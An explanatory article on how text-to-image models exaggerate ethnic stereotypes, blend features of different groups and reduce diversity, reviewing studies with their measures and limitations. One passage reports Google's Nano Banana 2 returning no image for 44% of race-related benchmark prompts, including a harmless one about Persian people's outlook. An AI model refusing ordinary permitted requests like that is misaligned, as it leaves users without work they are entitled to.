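# Stereotype amplification in text-to-image models: blended ethnic features and lost diversity

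## How an image generator turns a group name into a picture

Text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and the image tools in ChatGPT and Gemini, produce a picture from a written description called a prompt. Since 2022, when such tools came into wide use, researchers have studied what happens when a prompt contains a group label, a word such as "Indian" or "Middle Eastern" that names an ethnic, national or cultural group. The pictures often show a narrow stereotype. Some mix the features of several groups in one figure, and members of a group tend to look alike.

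AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, used Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) to generate images of Middle Eastern people. Podell, English and colleagues (2023) introduced this model in *SDXL* and released its code and weights openly for Stability AI. Nearly all the men in the images had beards and brown skin and wore traditional dress. The women had almost identical skin tones and also appeared to wear traditional clothing. The researchers first noticed this in a very small random sample, as they acknowledge, and then measured the similarity of faces in 1,000 images per group. The words "Middle Eastern man" don't imply a beard or traditional dress, and many men in Beirut or Istanbul have neither, so both were added somewhere between the prompt and the finished image.

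### From prompt to picture

SDXL is a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Before this, a separate network called the text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that represents a word, a sentence or an image. Training places the embeddings of similar items close together.

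The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and compares the directions of two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The product a · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the arrows removes the effect of length. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. CLIP, an encoder from OpenAI, places texts and images in one shared space, so the same formula can compare a photograph with a sentence.

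The other ingredient is the speckle, a grid of random numbers. The central network takes in the grid, the current noise level and the embedded prompt, and predicts which part of the grid is noise. The program removes some of that noise and repeats the procedure; AlDahoul and colleagues used 40 steps per image. The broad layout settles before the fine detail. The prompt guides every step through cross-attention, which lets each region of the picture draw more heavily on some words than on others. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, added cross-attention to the design and moved the process into a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. A new grid of noise gives a new picture for the same prompt (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026), so one prompt can yield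 thousands of different men.

In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of research on bias, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) describe how each part of this pipeline could favour some appearances over others. If the text encoder ties "doctor" mainly to male embeddings, the range of likely doctors narrows before image generation begins. The denoising network learns the skews of its training images. Compression may discard fine details of faces and skin tones that were rare in training, though Smith and colleagues offer this as a possibility and give no measurement of it.

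### Why a short prompt leaves so much open

The network learned to remove noise from captioned images. During training, the program adds random noise ε to an image and gives the network f the noisy image x, the noise level t and the caption c. The network predicts the noise, and the program adjusts the network to reduce the squared error between the true and predicted noise, ‖ε − f(x, t, c)‖².

When many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one, the prediction with the smallest squared error points towards their average, weighted by how often each kind of image occurs with such a caption. At the first steps of generation the grid is almost pure noise, so the prediction depends almost entirely on the prompt and on the images that usually accompanied similar captions in training.

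A short prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified, so the model fills in details such as a man's age, facial hair, clothes and surroundings from the distribution it has learned. If that distribution matched the training data exactly, and 60% of the men in training images matching the prompt had beards, about 60% of the generated men would too. When nearly all of them do, either the matching training images were almost as uniform, or some later step pushed the pictures towards the typical case. One possible cause is the guidance scale, a sampling setting that makes images follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. Captions also matter, because people caption photographs differently from the way they write prompts. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) traces much of the apparent exaggeration of gender in Stable Diffusion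 to that mismatch.

### The LAION training data

Researchers have to look at the training images to decide between these explanations, but for most image generators only the company can see them. Stable Diffusion is the main exception, which is why so much of the evidence comes from it. Its early versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) assembled it because the datasets behind CLIP and its successors were private.

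Schuhmann and colleagues started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and took every image that had alt-text, a short description used by screen readers and search engines, as its caption. Many of these captions are terse. For example, a search of the collection for "A dog rolling in the snow at sunset" returns a picture captioned "sun snow dog". They then used CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between each image and its caption, and dropped English pairs below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. The filter removes pairs whose captions have nothing to do with their pictures. In principle, it can also discard a correctly captioned photograph of someone whose looks are far from CLIP's embedding of the group label, in which case some diversity would be lost before the image generator was trained.

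Of the pairs that remained, 2.32 billion have English text, and these supplied most of Stable Diffusion's training data. Stability AI acknowledges in its model card for Stable Diffusion 2.1 that texts and images from communities that use other languages are poorly covered, and that "white and western cultures are often set as the default". A cultural default is the use of one group's appearance or customs to represent a wider category. Schuhmann and colleagues had advised against using the collection in its existing form for anything except academic research.

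### Stereotyped traits, blending and homogenization

A stereotyped trait is a feature commonly associated with a group that appears in an image without the user requesting it, such as a beard or a robe. Smith and colleagues also count settings, posture and signs of wealth or poverty. Blending occurs when features from different groups appear in one image, such as a Gulf headdress with a Moroccan robe. Homogenization means that generated images of a group resemble each other more than real members of the group do.

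SDXL's pictures of Middle Eastern men combine stereotyped traits with homogenization, but either can occur without the other. A hundred pictures of men in robes would all contain the stereotype, yet the set would still have variety if the men's faces, ages and builds clearly differed. A hundred near-copies of one clean-shaven man in a grey shirt would have hardly any variety and no stereotyped trait. Blending can occur without stereotyping or homogenization. The errors reported in the survey by Smith and colleagues include "White torsos with Black limbs", a mixture that belongs to no group's stereotype and can differ from one picture to the next. When blending and stereotyping occur together, as they often do, the result is a stereotyped composite, a figure or scene that combines traits associated with one or more groups but that few members of those groups would recognise as typical.

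Homogenization is a property of a set of images, so no single picture can show it. AlDahoul and colleagues computed each image's cosine similarity to every other image of the same group and averaged the results. The kind of similarity this score measures depends on the encoder. They used a face-recognition encoder on cropped faces, so identical clothing would barely have raised the score. A CLIP embedding of the whole picture would also reflect the clothing and background.

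### Ethnicity, nationality, perceived race and skin tone

These effects concern how a group looks in the pictures. Many studies instead examine who appears when the prompt is neutral, meaning it names no group, as in "a photo of a person". *Visualizing gamer identity through text-to-image AI* calls the first issue presentation bias and the second representational bias. Studying either one requires researchers to sort people into categories, and these categories differ between studies.

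Ethnicity means shared ancestry, language and customs, while nationality means belonging to a state. *The Israeli Face Database (IFD)* presents a multi-ethnic collection from a single country, so the prompt "an Israeli person" specifies a nationality but not an ethnicity. "Middle Eastern" specifies neither, because it refers to a region where Arabs, Persians, Turks, Kurds, Jews and others live.

Perceived race is the racial category that a viewer or software assigns to a face. AlDahoul and colleagues built a classifier with six categories (Asian, Black, Indian, Latinx, Middle Eastern and White), and they stress that it predicts perceived race, which may differ from how a person identifies. The classifier treats "Indian" as a race, although in most prompts the word refers to a nationality. Skin tone is a colour, which software can measure from the pixels. It cannot replace race in an audit,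 because skin tone alone does not distinguish an Asian face from an equally light White one.

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) audited three newer models in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, measuring perceived race, skin tone and image similarity separately. They note that race has no scientific definition and use US census categories because these have social and political weight. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo's ranking depended on the measure used. It was the worst of the three on racial mix, which strayed furthest from the census, but the best on skin tone, where it produced the widest range.

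### Baselines for bias amplification

Bias amplification means that a skew is larger in the generated images than in some baseline. Seshadri and colleagues use the term strictly, with the training data as the baseline. Other studies compare the images with real-world statistics, such as census or employment figures, or with an equal split among groups. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) object to this looser use, because a model can deviate from real-world statistics just by copying a skew in its training images, without amplifying it. A copied skew calls for better data, while amplification calls for changes to training or sampling.

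AlDahoul and colleagues used SDXL to generate 10,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a person", and their classifier labelled 47% of the people White. For comparison, they ran the same classifier on 88,714 faces from LAION-5B.

| | White | Men |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL images | 47% | 65% |
| LAION-5B sample | 63% | 50% |
| Equal split | about 17% | 50% |

White people, at 47%, appear almost three times as often as they would under an equal split among six categories. Their share is smaller than in the training data, however, so by the strict definition the White majority is not amplified. The surplus of men counts as amplification on both comparisons. A comparison with real-world statistics also depends on the population chosen, because 47% is below the White share of the United States and far above that of the world.

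The LAION figures should be read with some caution too. AlDahoul and colleagues kept only images that matched one of five keywords, such as "face" or "woman", so their sample may not have the same racial mix as the full training data. They also treat LAION-5B as SDXL's training data, but Stability AI documented LAION training only for earlier versions of Stable Diffusion.

Studies of occupations have the same problem. Smith and colleagues cite an audit in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce statistics. *BAFIS* (2026) tested models with English and German prompts and found no increase in bias relative to German labour statistics, although earlier work had found an increase relative to US statistics. The choice of country may explain part of that difference.

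### Image generators in 2026

Most people who make images in 2026 use newer systems than SDXL. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), users of the company's products alone create 4 billion images a week. These systems differ from the pipeline above in ways that affect how a stereotype can be traced to its cause.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as a native part of its general model GPT-4o, unlike its earlier DALL·E series, so the generator can use everything the model has learned from text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode in the successor that adds reasoning and web search and turns a basic prompt into a detailed image. Google's Nano Banana Pro also reasons before it generates, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*.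 When a model reasons first, a detail like a beard may be chosen explicitly in text before any drawing starts. It is unknown whether OpenAI's model still draws by diffusion, and the company's research lead, Boyuan Chen, declined to answer, according to Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists public internet data, material from partners, and data from users and human trainers as training data, but no collection that outsiders could search as they can search LAION.

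Image generators still fill in details that the prompt leaves out. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) reports on 250 images from each of two models, GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4, made from prompts about software work. In the databases, debugging and individual programming categories, more than 95% of the single-person images from both models showed someone with light skin.

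Some current systems also sometimes return no picture. In the tests for *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Google's Nano Banana 2 produced no image for 44.0% of the prompts about race. It refused the prompt "Persian people described in terms of their social and cultural outlook" in all three attempts. GPT Image 2 failed on only 0.3% of all requests, so the two models' average bias scores are based on different sets of prompts.

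## Stereotyped traits that a single group name brings in

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts that differed only in nationality (*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, 2022). For "a photo of an American man with his car", the car was shiny and new. When they changed "American" to "Ethiopian" or "Iraqi", the car was broken down. Houses followed the same pattern. "An Ethiopian man" often produced someone who looked malnourished, and "an Iraqi man" could produce scenes of war and military force. The group label therefore changed the man's body, possessions and surroundings, as well as his clothes.

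Naming a place had a similar effect on pictures without people. The researchers generated household objects with no place named, then added "in North America", "in Asia" or "in Africa" to the prompts. Every backyard and 96% of the kitchens generated without a place name were closest to the North American versions, as measured by CLIP embeddings, which makes North America the cultural default. The African versions showed signs of poverty.

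Bianchi and colleagues printed two random images for each nationality prompt and gave no counts. They chose striking examples to draw attention to the risk. The images show that Stable Diffusion could produce these stereotypes from ordinary prompts, but not how often it did.

### Asking for the opposite

Bianchi and colleagues tried to remove these stereotypes by rewording the prompt, with little success. For "a photo of an African man and his mansion", the model still drew a simple or damaged building. For "a wealthy African man and his house", it put the man in a suit but left the house much the same. Most images for "a white poor person" still showed people with darker skin, with features such as blue eyes added. Google Image Search did return an African man in front of an ornate house, so such photographs existed on the web.

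OpenAI's DALL·E had a similar problem despite its safeguards against bias. It drew a plainer, more worn house beside an African man than beside an American man. When the prompt put both men beside the same house, the house was in good condition.

Michigan Public (2023) reported a related failure in Midjourney 5.1. A researcher working with the anthropologist Koen Peeters Grietens could generate Black African doctors and suffering white children separately, but had trouble generating images of the doctors treating the children. For some prompts about doctors helping children in Africa, the model also put giraffes and elephants beside the physicians. Training images may rarely have shown Black African doctors treating white children, so the model may have defaulted to the usual pairing of roles.

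### Counting stereotypes for 135 nationalities

*ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) uses counts rather than examples to study stereotypes in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The team began with SeeGULL, an existing dataset that pairs groups with stereotyped attributes, such as "Mexicans, sombrero". It contains 1,994 different attributes, many of which cannot be shown in a picture, such as "kind". Three annotators rated whether each attribute could be depicted, and the team kept the 385 that all three said could be. These included "poor", because viewers can infer it from what they see.

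The team then generated 15 images for each of 135 nationalities, 2,025 in all, from plain prompts such as "a photo of Indian person". Annotators saw each image without its nationality, next to a list of attributes. Half the attributes were stereotypes of that nationality, and half were random visual attributes not linked to it. The annotators ticked the attributes they saw and drew a box around the evidence. Three people judged each of 40,057 image-attribute pairs.

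If annotators saw an attribute offered n times for a nationality and ticked it k times, its likelihood L is k/n. For "poor" and Bangladeshis, L was about 0.5. Averaging over attributes gives the stereotypical tendency of a group:

θ = L(stereotypical) / L(random)

Across all groups, stereotypical attributes were about three times as likely to appear as random ones. The ratio is less reliable for individual nationalities, because the likelihood of random attributes, its denominator, is often close to zero. The ratio is about 27 for both Sudanese and Nigerians, yet the average likelihood of a stereotype was 0.38 for Sudanese and only 0.08 for Nigerians. For the French, random attributes were slightly more common than stereotypes.

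The results also depend on what SeeGULL lists. It has 63 visual stereotypes for Australians but only one each for around 30 nationalities. Such a list can also miss patterns in the images. *SoS* (2026) tested the language of a prompt as a kind of group label and found that FLUX images from Chinese prompts covered 61.9% of the listed visual stereotypes of Chinese people, while those from Finnish prompts covered none of the Finnish ones. But models often drew snowy forests for Finnish prompts, and more than 68% of Stable Diffusion's images from them contained trees.

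### Stereotypical pull

Jha and colleagues also measured the failure that Bianchi and colleagues had met with the mansion. For each nationality they generated a default set of images d ("a Bangladeshi person"), a stereotypical set s ("a poor Bangladeshi person") and a non-stereotypical set ns ("a rich Bangladeshi person"). S is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of two sets. The stereotypical pull is then:

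pull = S(d, s) − S(d, ns)

A positive result means that the default pictures look more like the stereotype than like its alternative. The result was positive for 121 of the 135 nationalities, and Japanese was among the exceptions.

| Nationality | S(d, s) | S(d, ns) | Pull | S(s, ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudanese | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Bangladeshi | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
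| Swiss | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Canadian | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| Japanese | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.03 | 0.86 |

Jha and colleagues conclude that the pull is stronger for the Global South, a common name for Latin America, Africa and much of Asia and Oceania. The last column supports this in the sense that the stereotype is harder to avoid by changing the prompt for these groups. Stereotypical and non-stereotypical pictures of Bangladeshis were very similar, so changing "poor" to "rich" had little effect, whereas it clearly changed the pictures of Swiss people. This similarity may partly reflect a lack of variety in the pictures of groups from the Global South, whatever the prompt. The subtraction doesn't support the conclusion, since Canadians score far higher than South Sudanese. The added adjectives also differ between nationalities, so small gaps between two groups mean little.

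### Comparing the pictures with real life

A trait that SeeGULL lists as a stereotype may also be common among real members of the group. "Dark skin" is an example, and an accurate picture would then count against the model. Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS UNCOVERS*, avoid this by putting the real-world rate into their definition. Their stereotype score for a trait A and a group C, measured on a set of generated images D, is:

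Ψ = max(0, P(A | D, C) − P*(A | C))

P is the share of generated images that show the trait, and P* is the share of the real group that has it. The score counts only an excess in the direction of the stereotype. A model that drew mostly female doctors would be biased, but its score for the stereotype that doctors are men would be zero.

The images came from three open models: Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 (Black Forest Labs, 2024). Each model generated 2,000 images per nationality. The possible stereotypes came from ChatGPT, and CLIP classified whether each image showed them. The table gives some of the shares of images that showed a given stereotype.

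| Group and trait | Real-world rate used | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian, turban | 0.2% | 27.3% | 69.0% | 38.2% |
| Iranian, beard | 34% | 96.6% | 99.7% | 83.5% |
| Indian, tilak or bindi | 50% | 61.7% | 59.3% | 86.7% |
| Mexican, moustache | 25% | 77.8% | 34.1% | 84.7% |
| Mexican, sombrero | 50% | 56.6% | 17.6% | 58.6% |

Dehdashtian and colleagues say that newer models generally score lower, with exceptions, but those exceptions are large. Averaged over the five traits tested for Iranians, the score rose from 47 points in Stable Diffusion 2 to 55 in Stable Diffusion 3, and was 31 in FLUX.1. For Mexicans, Stable Diffusion 3 did much better, at 9 points, than the other two, which scored about 32 each. All three models scored 8 or 9 for Indians.

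Some of the real-world rates are guesses. Where the researchers lacked statistics, as for most clothing, they treated wearing an item as a choice and set the rate at 50%. That is too high for sombreros among Mexicans. With a more realistic rate of 1%, the sombrero score of Stable Diffusion 3 would rise from zero to about 17 points, and that of FLUX.1 from 9 to about 58. The turban result is more reliable because its baseline is a specific figure and the excess is very large.

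Naming a nationality in the prompt can also change traits unrelated to dress. In a smaller test with 100 images per model, 78% of the doctors from Stable Diffusion 3 were men. The share was 98% for "Indian doctor" and 100% for "Iranian doctor".

A low stereotype score can hide monotony, since a model could repeat one bearded and one clean-shaven man in the right proportions. The second OASIS measure, WALS, therefore estimates how much the images vary along a trait:

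WALS(A) = Σ σᵢ (δA · uᵢ) / Σ σᵢ

Here the uᵢ are the main directions in which the CLIP embeddings of the images differ, and σᵢ is the strength of each. δA is the direction of the trait, for example the text embedding of "beard" minus that of "no beard". Stable Diffusion 3 tended to have low values, so some of its lower stereotype scores came with less variety. Small differences in WALS deserve little weight because the sign of each uᵢ is arbitrary and the formula doesn't correct for it.

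### When the beard and turban appear

The other two OASIS tools look for the origin of these traits. StOP takes a cluster of similar images and searches for the caption s that fits them best:

s* = argmax over s of the average cos(text embedding of s, image embedding)

For a cluster of FLUX.1 images of Iranian men, the search produced captions containing "Imam" and "Sheikh". For Mexicans, it produced "brero", a fragment of "sombrero". FLUX.1 generated similar pictures when given one of these captions. This is only indirect evidence about FLUX.1, because the search relies on CLIP and the researchers picked the clusters by eye for their shared stereotypes.

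The stereotype propagation index (SPI) follows a single picture through its generation. At each step t, the network calculates a velocity v, which is the change it is about to make to the picture. The researchers also calculate the changes it would make for a description with the trait and for one without it, and subtract one from the other to get the direction δA. Then:

SPI(A, t) = cos(v, δA)

A positive value means that the step adds the trait. In one FLUX.1 picture of an Iranian person, age and beard took shape within the first three steps, and little changed after step 20. The researchers also extended the first step in a straight line to see what finished picture it pointed to. That picture showed a man with a turban and beard, even when the final image had neither. This fits the tendency, described in the previous section, of the first steps to move toward the average picture for a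 prompt.

### The same clothes for every activity

If a label mainly fills gaps in a short prompt, a more detailed prompt should weaken its effect. Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* by adding everyday activities such as cooking, hiking and getting groceries to the prompts. They use "exoticism" to mean exaggerating some features of a culture in a way that makes the depiction less accurate, and they look for features that persist when the prompt changes. They compared 13 Global South countries with the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, using SDXL for the measurements and DALL-E 3 for further examples.

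Each country's score is the cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings of images for prompts such as "person from Egypt" and "person from Egypt cooking". A high score means the activity barely changed the picture. The average was 0.74 for the 13 countries and 0.40 for the other three. Papua New Guinea had the highest score, 0.88, and the people pictured were shirtless with face paint whether they were cooking or on a flight. Even Colombia, the lowest of the 13 at 0.63, was well above the United Kingdom and Australia at 0.42.

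A repeated background would also raise the score. Ghosh and colleagues checked whether colour changes had produced misleadingly low scores and found no such cases. They report 25 images per prompt in the main text but two runs of each prompt and 960 images in total in the appendix, so the precision of the averages is unclear. The gap between the two groups of countries is nevertheless wide.

Naming a group within a country had similar effects. When prompts asked for baseball caps, SDXL drew them on Americans but still drew Indigenous Americans in feathered headgear. An Indian professor from the privileged Brahmin caste sat in what looked like a classroom, while a Dalit professor, from a group long treated as "untouchable", taught outdoors with students on the ground. A Muslim surgeon wore a religious skullcap instead of a surgical cap. These are selected examples, so they show that such pictures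 occur, but not how often.

Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, covered far more countries and counted clothing directly. For each of 206 countries, DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview (also called Nano Banana Pro) each made one picture of people doing each of five activities: cooking at home, drinking coffee in a coffee shop, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop. The resulting 2,060 images were labelled by hand.

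Traditional clothing appeared in 28.4% of the images, with rates of 31.1% for DALL-E 3 and 25.7% for Gemini. Regions differed much more than the models did, and the rate was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. Gemini's cooking pictures showed people in traditional dress for 19 of the 21 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The rate also varied by activity. It was 44.7% for cooking and 12.1% for laptop work, where many pictures showed only the upper body.

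For jogging and soccer, Alsudais also recorded clothes that would get in the way of the sport. These appeared in 13.6% of DALL-E 3's pictures and 18.2% of Gemini's, so Gemini, the newer model, did slightly better on traditional dress but worse on impractical dress. Each model made only one picture per country and activity, so the result for any single country could be due to chance. Alsudais repeated one soccer prompt five times with each model, and nine of the ten pictures had clothes that were both traditional and impractical. The regional totals are more reliable because they are based on many more pictures.

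### OpenAI and Google models in 2026

Recent systems still show this pattern. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) covers DALL-E 3, OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Imagen, all of which can rewrite a user's prompt before generating an image. For India, the image models added bindis, dhotis and curry even when given the user's original prompt, so rewriting cannot be the only source of these traits.

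*IMPLICIT-Bench* tested image models on 1,831 prompts that leave the stereotyped trait unstated, and a vision-language model scored the pictures for bias from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49, Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16, and Stable Diffusion 3, a model from 2024, averaged 3.22. GPT Image 2's pictures matched 99.6% of the prompts, compared with 77.9% for Stable Diffusion 3, so much better instruction following did not come with less bias. These averages combine race with other subjects such as religion and profession, and the comparison did not include OpenAI's newer Images 2.6.

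*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) reports more stereotyping in comics and storyboards than in photographs. With English prompts, Nano Banana 2's bias score was 27.5 percentage points higher for comics than for photographs. Its score for photographs was 17.4 points higher with Korean prompts than with English ones. Most of the studies above used English prompts and photographs, so they may understate the stereotyping that some users see.

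### When a recognisable cue becomes a stereotype

Someone who types "a Mexican man" may want a picture that others will recognise as Mexican. If so, a sombrero is reasonable, and a clean-shaven man in an office might look as if the word had made no difference. The label does have to change something, since *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 overwhelmingly draw white, light-skinned people when the prompt names no group. Jha and colleagues accept part of this objection. They do not call for pictures free of all stereotypical attributes, and they leave developers to decide what suits each use.

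The objection is right that a cue can identify a group without being typical of it. Suppose that 2% of a group wear a turban and 0.1% of everyone else do. A turban is 20 times as common in the group, which makes it a good clue, yet 98% of the group don't wear one. A single picture with a turban satisfies the request, but if 69 of every 100 pictures have one, as in Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of Iranians, people who see many of them get a false idea of the group. Each user may be content with one picture even when the full set is badly skewed, so judging the frequency requires a large set of pictures and a real-world rate to compare it with.

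Some stereotyped traits are a problem even in a single picture. A broken car doesn't help anyone recognise an Ethiopian, because poor people live in every country, and it links the group's name to something demeaning. SDXL drew modern Egyptians in the nemes, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs, which is recognisable but thousands of years out of date. A robe on a soccer player doesn't fit the activity the user asked for. When a user writes "mansion" and gets a hut, or "cap" and gets feathers, the picture contradicts the request, so the user's wishes can't justify it.

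The need to make nationalities recognisable also doesn't explain why SDXL shows some in national costume and not others. Its pictures of British people showed them cooking in aprons and playing golf in polo shirts, with nothing that marked them as British. If every nationality had to be recognisable at a glance, they would need national costume too. A street sign, a dish on the table or the style of a building could identify Mexico or Egypt just as well, and people could then be dressed for what they are doing.

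Ghosh and colleagues suggest adding a question to the program, such as whether the user would like to see sombreros. The answer would distinguish people who want a festival costume from those who want an ordinary man from Mexico City. It wouldn't settle how the group wishes to appear, and Alsudais points out that its members are likely to disagree about that.

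## How features of different groups are blended in one image

A prompt that names one group can also produce an image with features of another. A prompt for a South Asian family may produce an Indian one because the model defaults to one culture within the wider category. An image of Kazakhstan may mix Kazakh dress with that of neighbouring peoples. When a prompt names two identities, such as an Asian man and his white wife, the model may confuse them or leave one out. Automated judges often mix up neighbouring countries too, so much of the evidence comes from small groups of people who know the cultures well.

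### India as the default for South Asia

Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, asked 36 people with knowledge of Pakistan (15), India (13) or Bangladesh (8) to judge pictures from four models, including DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. Seventeen were academic researchers, and nine worked in museums, the arts or similar fields. The participants discussed good and bad portrayals of their cultures in a first focus group and afterwards suggested prompts. Qadri's team drew up 120 prompts from these and ran each on two of the models. In a second focus group, each participant looked at four pictures for each of four or five prompts.

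Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants thought the clothes in pictures of a "South Asian family" looked Indian. The word "Deshi", which refers specifically to Bangladeshis, produced pictures of people who seemed to come from Rajasthan in north-western India. Naming Bangladesh in the prompt didn't always prevent such mix-ups. Pictures for "Bangladeshi Language Day" contained Hindi text, although the day honours a campaign for the Bengali language. The men in pictures of the Bangladesh Liberation War wore turbans, which reminded one participant of the Indian army.

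For prompts such as "Indian women" and "Indian food", participants saw mostly upper-caste, northern Indian subjects. A Dalit academic pointed out that "Indian cultural dancers" produced images of upper-caste forms such as Bharatnatyam but not the folk dancers of more marginalised castes. When a prompt asked for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, the models still showed an upper-caste celebration. When a prompt named no region, as in "a photo of a house of worship", the models generated churches that looked American.

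The 36 participants could reliably identify some of these errors, since even one person who reads Bengali can tell that the writing in a picture is Hindi. But four pictures per prompt are too few to show how common the errors are, as Qadri and colleagues acknowledge, and the researchers chose which pictures to show. All the participants spoke English, and many were probably urban and upper-class, so other South Asians might have objected to different things. The first focus group may also have prompted participants to look for bad portrayals in the second.

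### Light-skinned people as the default for Oceania

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, used computation to look for defaults in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 50 pictures for "a front-facing photo of a person from Oceania" and 50 for each of three countries in the region, and did the same for other continents. They compared every picture for a continent with every picture for a country, 2,500 pairs per country, and averaged the cosine similarities of the CLIP embeddings. The ranges below cover prompts for a person, a man, a woman and a person of nonbinary gender.

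| Continent in the prompt | Most similar country tested | Least similar country tested |
|---|---|---|
| Oceania | Australia, 0.68–0.77 | Papua New Guinea, 0.23–0.31 |
| Asia | Japan, 0.70–0.79 | Bangladesh, 0.42–0.49 |
| Africa | Ethiopia, 0.64–0.79 | Egypt, 0.30–0.34 |
| Europe | United Kingdom, 0.52–0.60 | Russia, 0.37–0.49 |

Ghosh and Caliskan interpret the Oceania scores as the erasure of Indigenous peoples, who they say are a majority in the region. The majority claim is doubtful, because more than half of Oceania's population lives in Australia, where only about 4% are Indigenous. An accurate set of pictures would show a large Indigenous minority, and an average score can't distinguish such a set from one with no Indigenous people. For example, if a fifth of the Oceania pictures scored 0.8 against Papua New Guinea and the rest scored 0.2, the average would be 0.32, almost the same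 as the 0.31 that Ghosh and Caliskan found for "person".

The pictures themselves are better evidence. Ghosh and Caliskan also compared them by eye, and Ghosh told the University of Washington (2023) that there was "a near-complete erasure" of Indigenous identities. The university printed four of the Oceania pictures, all of light-skinned people, but four pictures prove little. If 10 of the 50 pictures showed people who looked Papua New Guinean, four chosen at random would still include none of them about 40% of the time. Counting all 50 would show whether the erasure was nearly complete.

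### Neighbouring cultures in one picture

*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) is a similar study of Google's Gemini. The researchers generated 312 pictures, three for each of 13 prompts in each of eight countries: Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. Sixteen outside evaluators and researchers from the same cultures rated the pictures of their own culture, after writing down what they expected the pictures to contain and leave out. Workshops with another 34 people had shaped the method.

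In the pictures of Kazakhstan, the evaluators saw Kyrgyz, Uzbek, Mongolian, Chinese, Georgian and Russian elements. One outfit combined Kazakh, Uzbek and Russian features. The South Korean group noticed Chinese and Japanese elements and found the mixture demeaning or insensitive, since people often misunderstand East Asian cultures. Some elements came from much further away, such as American school buses in pictures of other countries.

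Evaluators can easily miss features borrowed from another group. One picture of "a person in Switzerland" showed Bavarian lederhosen. The only Swiss German evaluator gave it 1 out of 5 for coherence, while the two French-speaking Swiss evaluators gave it 4 and 5. The choice of evaluators can matter more than their number, since adding more French-speaking Swiss would probably have raised the average without making the picture any more accurate.

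The small sample of 39 pictures per country also limits this study. Gemini often returned suspiciously similar pictures when given similar prompts within a short time, and Kiden and colleagues suspect that it reused parts of earlier results. If so, the 39 pictures show less of the model's range than 39 independent ones would.

For Indigenous Australians, the published evidence consists of single examples. *How AI images are 'flattening' Indigenous cultures* (McMullan and Stasiuk, 2025) describes a generated picture of an elderly First Nations man in a traditional Papuan headdress. Early versions of Midjourney produced what looked like African tribespeople for the prompt "Indigenous Australians". The article also cites a National Indigenous Times report about AI-generated stock images on Adobe's platform, in which some figures had random body markings that had no cultural meaning but that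 an outsider could easily take for traditional ones.

### Two identities in one prompt

In 2024, Verge reporter Mia Sato tried dozens of times to get Meta's image generator to show an East Asian man with a white woman, using prompts such as "Asian man and white wife". According to VentureBeat's *Meta's image generator has a problem with some mixed-race couples and friends*, the generator kept returning two Asian people. The only accurate couple came from a request for an Asian woman with a Caucasian husband. OECD's *Meta's AI Image Generator Criticized for Racial Bias in Depicting Mixed-Race Couples* (2024) lists the case as an AI incident.

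Newer models can also show a different demographic attribute from the one directly requested. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026) report this in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, which used Qwen-Image-2512, Flux-2-dev and a HiDream model. However, mislabelling the finished picture would look the same in the results.

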